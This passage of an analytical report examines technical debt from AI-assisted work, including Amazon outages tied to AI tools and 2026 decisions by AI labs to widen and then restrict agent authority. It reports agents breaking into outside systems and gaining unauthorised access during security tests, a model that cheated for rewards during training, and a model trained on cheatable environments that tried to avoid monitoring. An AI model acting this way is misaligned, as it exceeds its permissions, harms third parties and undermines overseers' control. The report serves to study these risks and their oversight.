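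Other results are mixed. He, Agarwal and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Borg and others in which later developers had no more trouble extending code written with AI than code written without it. They also cite a study by Xu and others in which the extra output left more maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. Both findings can be true if most AI-written code is easy enough to maintain but there is much more of it.

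### Which debts researchers write about

Programs that contain AI models can accumulate other kinds of debt, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on these in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*. They selected 60 peer-reviewed studies from 1,351 search results, identified 31 kinds of debt in them, and linked these to 6 safety hazards and 12 security weaknesses.

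| Kind of debt | What it means | Studies reporting it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data debt | Poor-quality data, or changes to data that nobody tracked | 27 (45%) |
| Glue code | Improvised code that connects separate tools | 18 (30%) |
| Test debt | Missing or outdated tests | 17 (28%) |
| Documentation debt | Missing or outdated explanations | 15 (25%) |
| Hidden feedback loops | Systems that influence each other unnoticed | 9 (15%) |
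| Correction cascades | Models that patch other models' errors | 4 (7%) |

In an example of data debt, a bank renames some fields in its transaction records without telling the people who run its fraud model. The model misreads the data and starts to flag honest customers.

These percentages count papers, so they are a poor guide to how common each problem is in companies. Ten papers on data debt in the same set of public programs would count ten times as much as one survey that found correction cascades in 1,000 banks. Researchers also write more about problems they can see from outside, and missing tests in public code are easier to spot than one model correcting another inside a bank.

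Tukur and colleagues included only studies that explicitly discuss technical debt in AI systems, so their selection also leaves out organisations without a problem. A manager can use their list to learn what to look for, but not to estimate how much debt she will find or whether it will be larger next year.

### Amazon's outages

Amazon's internal worries about AI and safeguards became public, which is rare for a large company. In March 2026, its shopping website and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't check out or see prices. The company's e-commerce division then asked engineers to attend a normally optional weekly meeting.

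The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for the meeting, which the newspaper had seen. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months, with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". According to the report, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

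Amazon disputes much of this. In its public reply, the company says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It also says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI are false. Roytburg (2026) presents the competing accounts in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. She reports that, according to the Financial Times, somebody deleted the reference to generative AI from the document before the meeting. She also cites documents CNBC obtained, in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

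The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the extra checks were to last 90 days and cover about 335 systems. If they applied to all changes in those systems, whether or not engineers used AI to write them, Amazon could have tightened its checks without a special rule for AI. That would reconcile some of the conflicting reports, but not Treadwell's reported sentence about senior sign-off.

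In the one incident that Amazon does connect with AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still says the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems allowed an engineer's mistake to have a wider effect than it should have.

Even on Amazon's account, at least two weaknesses combined. Somebody had left a page out of date, which is documentation debt, and a safeguard that should have contained the mistake was missing or too weak. The AI tool turned the old page into advice that an engineer acted on. An engineer who had read the page directly might have noticed its date. This is an example of an old shortcut becoming more harmful because of a newer practice, although one incident can't show how often that happens.

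In a similar earlier dispute, the Financial Times reported that a tool for tracking cloud costs was down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and stressed that the problem affected one service in one of 39 regions. Whether one calls this an AI failure or a human one, somebody had given the agent more access than it should have had, and the agent's action turned that mistake into an outage.

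To show that AI had made outages more common, Amazon would have to publish how many changes engineers made with and without AI, and how many of each caused an incident. If engineers used AI for 60% of changes and those changes caused 60% of incidents, AI would not have raised the risk per change, even if incidents had doubled because engineers made twice as many changes. Engineers also told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents to handle, which Amazon denies. Amazon cut jobs and increased its use of AI over the same period, so the effects of each can't be separated by looking at when the outages happened.

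Senior sign-off would also take a lot of time. If ten junior engineers each submitted 44 pull requests a month, as the developers in the 2× company did, a senior engineer would have 440 to approve. At ten minutes each, that is about 73 hours a month, or nearly half her working time. She would soon be tempted to approve them without comment.

### Skill without the machine

Organisations can lose the ability to check an AI system even if they keep the same people. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced image-recognition AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths.

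They compared 795 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 performed without AI in the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the fall can't be explained by trainees who had never learned to work alone.

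The study was observational and compared different patients at different times. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and other factors, but the patients in the second period may still have been less likely to have adenomas, and the doctors may have been busier. A randomised trial would need to assign some doctors to work with AI for several months and others to work without it, then compare how both groups perform without AI.

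It is also unclear whether the doctors had lost a skill. After getting used to a system that marks suspicious spots, they may have searched less actively when it was switched off. That habit might disappear after a week of practice, whereas a lost skill could take months to rebuild. Three months of data can't show whether detection would have kept falling, levelled off or recovered.

Even so, the result matters to any organisation that relies on staff to take over if the AI fails. A loan officer who has spent a year reading the system's summaries may still know how to assess a bakery but no longer think to ask about its biggest customer. A bank could check for this fairly cheaply by giving officers a few old applications each quarter without the system's advice and comparing their estimates with what happened.

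Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, extends the worry from individuals to whole organisations. He argues that plausible AI output first masks an organisation's dependence on skilled people, so managers conclude that they have replaced the skill and stop hiring. The organisation's capability then erodes, because fewer juniors learn the work and fewer experienced people remain to teach them or to deal with an unfamiliar failure. He calls the result *capability debt*.

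Rohde's paper combines other people's findings and reports no new data, so it is an argument about what could happen. The argument is reasonable for jobs that people learn mainly by doing the easier parts, as junior programmers and loan officers do. Its weakest assumption is that companies won't notice the problem in time or find other ways to train people. Rohde accepts that AI can complement people in well-governed settings. Researchers could test the argument by following companies that cut junior hiring after adopting AI and comparing their recovery times after serious failures with those of similar companies that kept hiring juniors.

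### Work that colleagues have to repair

Some shortcuts waste the company's time almost immediately, but not the time of the person who took them. *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (2025), by researchers from BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab, defines *workslop* as AI-made work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. An example would be a three-page credit memo that omits the fact that the bakery's lease is about to expire.

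The researchers surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States online. About 40% said they had received such work in the past month, and they estimated that each instance took nearly two hours to deal with. The researchers multiplied that time by people's salaries and put the cost at $186 a month for each affected worker.

Respondents made these estimates from memory and may have remembered the most annoying cases best. They also had to guess whether AI had produced the work, and the survey did not compare it with the poor memos that colleagues wrote before AI. BetterUp sells coaching to companies, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The survey is better evidence that many office workers resent this kind of work than it is of what the work costs.

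If a sender saves an hour on a memo and the recipient spends two repairing it, the company loses an hour, but the problem goes no further. Debt arises when the recipient is too busy to repair the memo and forwards it. The next reader then has a document that two people seem to have approved. The survey didn't follow individual documents, so it can't show how often this happens, although a company could trace a sample through its own systems.

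### The missing data

Accumulation has the best support of the three links, at least in software. Warnings and complexity stayed higher after projects adopted Cursor, and the 2× company built up many more changes that no person had reviewed. There is also some evidence that messy code slows later work. None of these studies shows that existing shortcuts cause people to take new ones, which the compounding claim requires. The evidence of harm consists of one documented incident, Amazon's outdated wiki, and one observational study, on colonoscopy. Neither provides a rate that a manager could use for another organisation.

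A company could measure the harm directly with a randomised trial. It would choose changes that could do little damage, have people review a random half and leave the rest to software, then record every defect and every hour of later repair for at least a year. If 1% of the changes reviewed by people eventually caused an incident, compared with 1.5% of the others, the company would need about 7,700 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 2× company averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could have filled both groups in under three months.

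Testing for compounding takes longer, because the company has to change the amount of debt and watch what people do next. It could give randomly chosen teams a month to clear their backlog of missing tests and documents, and keep every team's targets the same. If those teams skipped fewer checks than the others six months later, old shortcuts would have been causing new ones. If all the teams skipped checks at the same rate, the deadlines would be the more likely cause, and clearing the backlog would not stop it from growing back.

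## How have AI companies widened and withdrawn AI authority?

AI companies use their own systems to write code and run research, so, like a bank, they must decide what to delegate and which checks to postpone. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their systems much more work and freedom, then took some of that freedom away after agents did things they weren't allowed to do. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which sell these systems and choose what to disclose.

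### Who writes the code and who checks it

Anthropic's language model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic could trace to Claude. Ordinary software generated some of the other lines, so people probably wrote less than 20%.

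Authorship doesn't show who approved the code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic acknowledges that counting lines overstates productivity. People or software must check all of that code, and Anthropic acknowledges that human review has become a bottleneck.

At Anthropic, an automated reviewer, which is a version of Claude, now reads proposed code changes before they can merge. Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which the original reviewers had missed. This supports using the automated reviewer alongside people, but gives little indication of how many bugs it would miss that people catch.

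### What "leads" means

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The index uses a scale from AL0 to AL5 that the research organisation Epoch AI developed. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels that matter most here:

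| Level | What the AI system does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AL0 | Nothing | All the work |
| AL3 ("collaborates") | Large parts of a task | Direct it closely |
| AL4 ("leads") | Most of a task, from a general instruction | Give the instruction and supervise |
| AL5 | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing |

More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4 and none was at AL5, so at least 64% was still at AL3. At AL4, a person still chooses the task and can stop it. But "supervise" could describe an engineer who tests everything or one who glances at a summary, and only the first has enough time and information for her approval to be a real decision.

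Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. If the models wrongly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, and 90% of the work was at one of those two levels, the true AL4 share would be about 19% rather than 26%. A constant error rate probably can't explain the growth since February, because it would have raised the February figure too.

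Software also does most of the monitoring. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitor checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 over the month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people. Business Today reports that this system flagged one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million, of which it passed people about one in every one or two million. Like a low override rate, these figures could mean either that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitors miss a lot.

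### The decisions people keep

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. People still set research priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

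Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure doesn't show how many tasks would have failed without intervention, or how often someone should have intervened but didn't. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded, and left out uncertain cases.

OpenAI found that high-level planning made up only a tiny part of the text its agents produced. This is weak evidence for the company's claim that people set the direction, because important decisions can be very short, such as one sentence choosing an experiment that will use a thousand hours of computing.

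Anthropic tested this kind of judgement more directly, using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had chosen a poor next step. It asked Claude models what to do instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the suggestion of the best model, Mythos Preview, to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In another 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

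The two results suggest that researchers should keep the final say for now. If a fifth of a researcher's choices are poor, Claude's suggestion would be better about 29% of the time (0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20%). It would be better more than half the time only if over two-thirds of her choices were poor. These estimates assume that the two sets of moments are typical and that the judge had no bias towards another copy of itself. Claude's suggestions could still be useful as a second opinion if the researcher can recognise the good ones.

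### Agents that exceeded their permission

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that their agents had gone further than anyone had authorised. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had compromised part of its research infrastructure and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident involving a Claude model. In all four Claude incidents, the models were taking part in security tests, for which Anthropic had removed some of their usual safeguards.

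Both companies then restricted their agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes two earlier interventions. Several of these decisions concerned *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it does well. A training *environment* is a set of these tasks and the rules for scoring them.

| When in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or restricted | How long it lasted |
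| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | Anthropic | Discarded part of a model's training after signs of cheating | Three days of training lost |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its production training environments | About a month |
| From 20 July | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| After the July incidents | Anthropic | Security tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
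| After the July incidents | Anthropic | Training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks, and longer for some |
| From 7 August | OpenAI | Work on its Astra model outside more secure research environments | No end date given |

On 20 July, OpenAI also shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Some work resumed under stronger controls, while other work remained paused.

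Neither company's own account names the person who ordered a pause. Anthropic comes closest, crediting its security team with starting a company-wide effort in April that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and teams had to meet strict criteria before they could go back. A manager who wanted to keep building features could not simply accept the risk on everyone's behalf.

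### The missing checks

Anthropic admits that its security tests had relied largely on one safeguard, the configuration of the test environment. It lacked three others that it says it needed:

- clear limits in the instructions to the model
- a procedure for verifying that an environment was closed off where it should be
- monitoring that could step in while a test was running.

The company's monitoring concentrated on training and everyday use by staff. It generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the tests had ended, and it most overlooked tests run by outside organisations. It now asks those organisations to check each test environment beforehand and to monitor the model throughout the test.

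A few extra safeguards can make a large difference. If one safeguard fails in one test out of 20, three such safeguards will all fail together in only one test out of 8,000, provided their failures are independent. But safeguards often share a weakness. For example, a monitor that has the same wrong description of the test as the model may not detect the problem.

The April freeze dealt with a problem that had developed more slowly. Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Automated checks flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and faults accumulated faster than staff could fix them. Anthropic also traced some training errors to misconfigurations, and in the process found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time.

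Debt had grown because new shortcuts exceeded repairs. Working faster might not have been enough to catch up, so Anthropic stopped adding to the backlog. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after someone had fixed them. This is a rare documented case of a company pausing work to clear a backlog of checks while its competitors presumably continued theirs.

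Even with the freeze, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. The reviewers may have grown used to the warnings, as NASA's engineers grew used to damaged seals, a process known as the normalisation of deviance. If most warnings were false, the reviewers may also have acted reasonably, but Anthropic hasn't published how many were.

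### Can skipped checks make a later model worse?

A flawed training environment matters more than an untidy file because a model can learn from the flaws. If a model repeatedly earns rewards by cheating, it may go on to cheat elsewhere, which would compound the problems left by skipped checks.

In a test, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model became willing to attack other systems to complete a task and tried to avoid monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several publicly available Claude models misbehaved to the same degree.

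The comparison with the earlier version of the model is the strongest part of the experiment, because the extra training was the main difference between the two versions. It shows that training concentrated on bad environments can cause serious misbehaviour, but not how much harm comes from a few flawed environments among many sound ones, which was Anthropic's situation.

It also doesn't explain the July incidents. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to them, but says they weren't the only cause. It is also investigating whether the models' own reasoning led them to conclude that the real systems they reached were part of the exercise. Claude had been told that it had no internet access when it did, so the instructions and the test were partly at fault, and better training would have removed only part of the risk.

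### Restricting one model moves work to another

A company can withdraw authority from a model without slowing down much overall. In the week after OpenAI placed new restrictions on Astra on 7 August, the computing power it allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

These percentages imply that the other models had been using almost three times as much computing power as Astra. For every 100 units Astra had been using, it lost about 59, while the others gained about 50 on top of their 293, so the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI says this pattern is consistent with researchers moving their work to models the restrictions didn't cover, and that staff reported doing so.

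That may have been a good outcome, because the restrictions were meant to limit what a particularly capable model could do, and weaker models may not have posed the same danger. But someone who hears that a company has "paused training" might think that research stopped. To judge a pause, outsiders need to know which models it covered and what the company did with the spare computing power.

The mix of work can also change without this showing in the total. Most of the Astra-class computing shown between 20 July and 6 August went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements. Counting those runs as ordinary training would make the company look less cautious than it was.

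### From a fixed limit to one that depends on rivals

Anthropic loosened a limit on itself in its Responsible Scaling Policy before it tightened the limits on its agents. The policy is a voluntary statement of the risks the company will accept in developing AI. TIME (2025) described it as a pledge not to release updates to Claude until they met strictly defined safety requirements.

The February 2026 version dropped the requirement to guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. According to Security Careers Help's summary of TIME's report, Anthropic instead promised to be more transparent about risks and to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development only if it believed both that it led in AI and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

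Under the new wording, Anthropic promises a delay only if both conditions are met. If it thinks a model is dangerous but also thinks a rival is ahead, it hasn't committed to wait. Two equally risky models could therefore be treated differently because a competitor had caught up in the meantime. In the behavioural theory of the firm, rivals' results influence a company's targets, and here they became part of Anthropic's stated risk tolerance.

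Anthropic has since argued against pausing alone, which it thinks would mainly change which company is in front. It would welcome more time to deal with the consequences of AI, but thinks a slowdown by careful companies could let less careful ones catch up and leave everyone less safe.

If a company believes that delaying a model would prevent harm worth 100 and cost it 40 in lost business, it should delay. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model anyway, the delay might prevent harm worth only 20, and the company should release its model. However, if every rival reasons this way, they may all release their models even though each would have preferred that they all wait.

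Anthropic proposes a coordinated pause that companies could verify, and expects that it would join one. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has also called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI still aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first, so its calls for coordination are weak evidence of how much risk it would accept on its own.

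Critics of voluntary policies object that collecting information about risks doesn't stop a company from training and releasing more powerful models. Under the new wording, Anthropic also decides for itself whether it is the leader and whether the risk is significant. The change also weakens an argument for the policy that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, made to TIME in 2025, when he said competitors would feel more incentive to copy the company if they saw the policy working. A company that promises only to match its competitors gives them less to copy, although Anthropic may still choose to surpass them.

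One defence of the change is that a promise a company would break under pressure gives the public little protection, while an honest statement of a weaker limit at least lets others plan for it. Anthropic now also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Goals can direct a company's effort, but a company that misses one can carry on, whereas a limit is supposed to make it stop. Anthropic has since argued in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient" and that governments need to do more.

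The pauses in April and August show that Anthropic will sometimes put checks ahead of speed. But they lasted weeks and affected only parts of its work, so they don't show whether it would hold back a whole model for months while a rival released one.

### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders have begun to examine how well the companies judge these risks. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automating AI research. Anthropic's evidence included a staff survey that METR thought too small and too loosely framed. METR also objected that AI could substantially speed up research, and so add to the danger, long before it could do all of the work.

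METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, was more favourable. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both judgements can be right, because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high. But if Anthropic failed to notice the crossing, its stated limits would have taken effect later than intended.

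On the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR guesses that much of this speedup came from AI itself, and it ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's caveats that the improvement may not extend to messier tasks that are harder to grade, and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger.

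METR had about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers can't check it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

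His reasons are plausible, but a company that wanted to hide embarrassing facts could give the same ones, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. It also had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, which is how the public knows about the redactions.

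Decisions to carry on are even harder to see than redacted evidence. Suppose managers at two companies each order six pauses in a year. At one, staff had proposed seven, and at the other, 60. The public record would look the same, although the second company might be much more tolerant of risk. (It might also have more nervous staff, so somebody would have to look at the rejected proposals.)

Companies can also disclose their decisions late. Anthropic published its own account of the February rollback and the April freeze on 31 August, after the summer's incidents. Those two decisions are evidence that companies sometimes tighten their limits without waiting for a public failure. The delay in publishing them shows how little an outsider could have learned from the companies' announcements earlier in the year.

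OpenAI said in September that it would start publishing regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents.

Reports of bad behaviour by agents would still leave out the risks that managers noticed and accepted. To cover those risks, the evaluators could record each proposed pause or serious objection, who had the authority to decide on it, and what happened next. Anthropic could publish the number of rejected proposals without telling competitors how to build a faster model.
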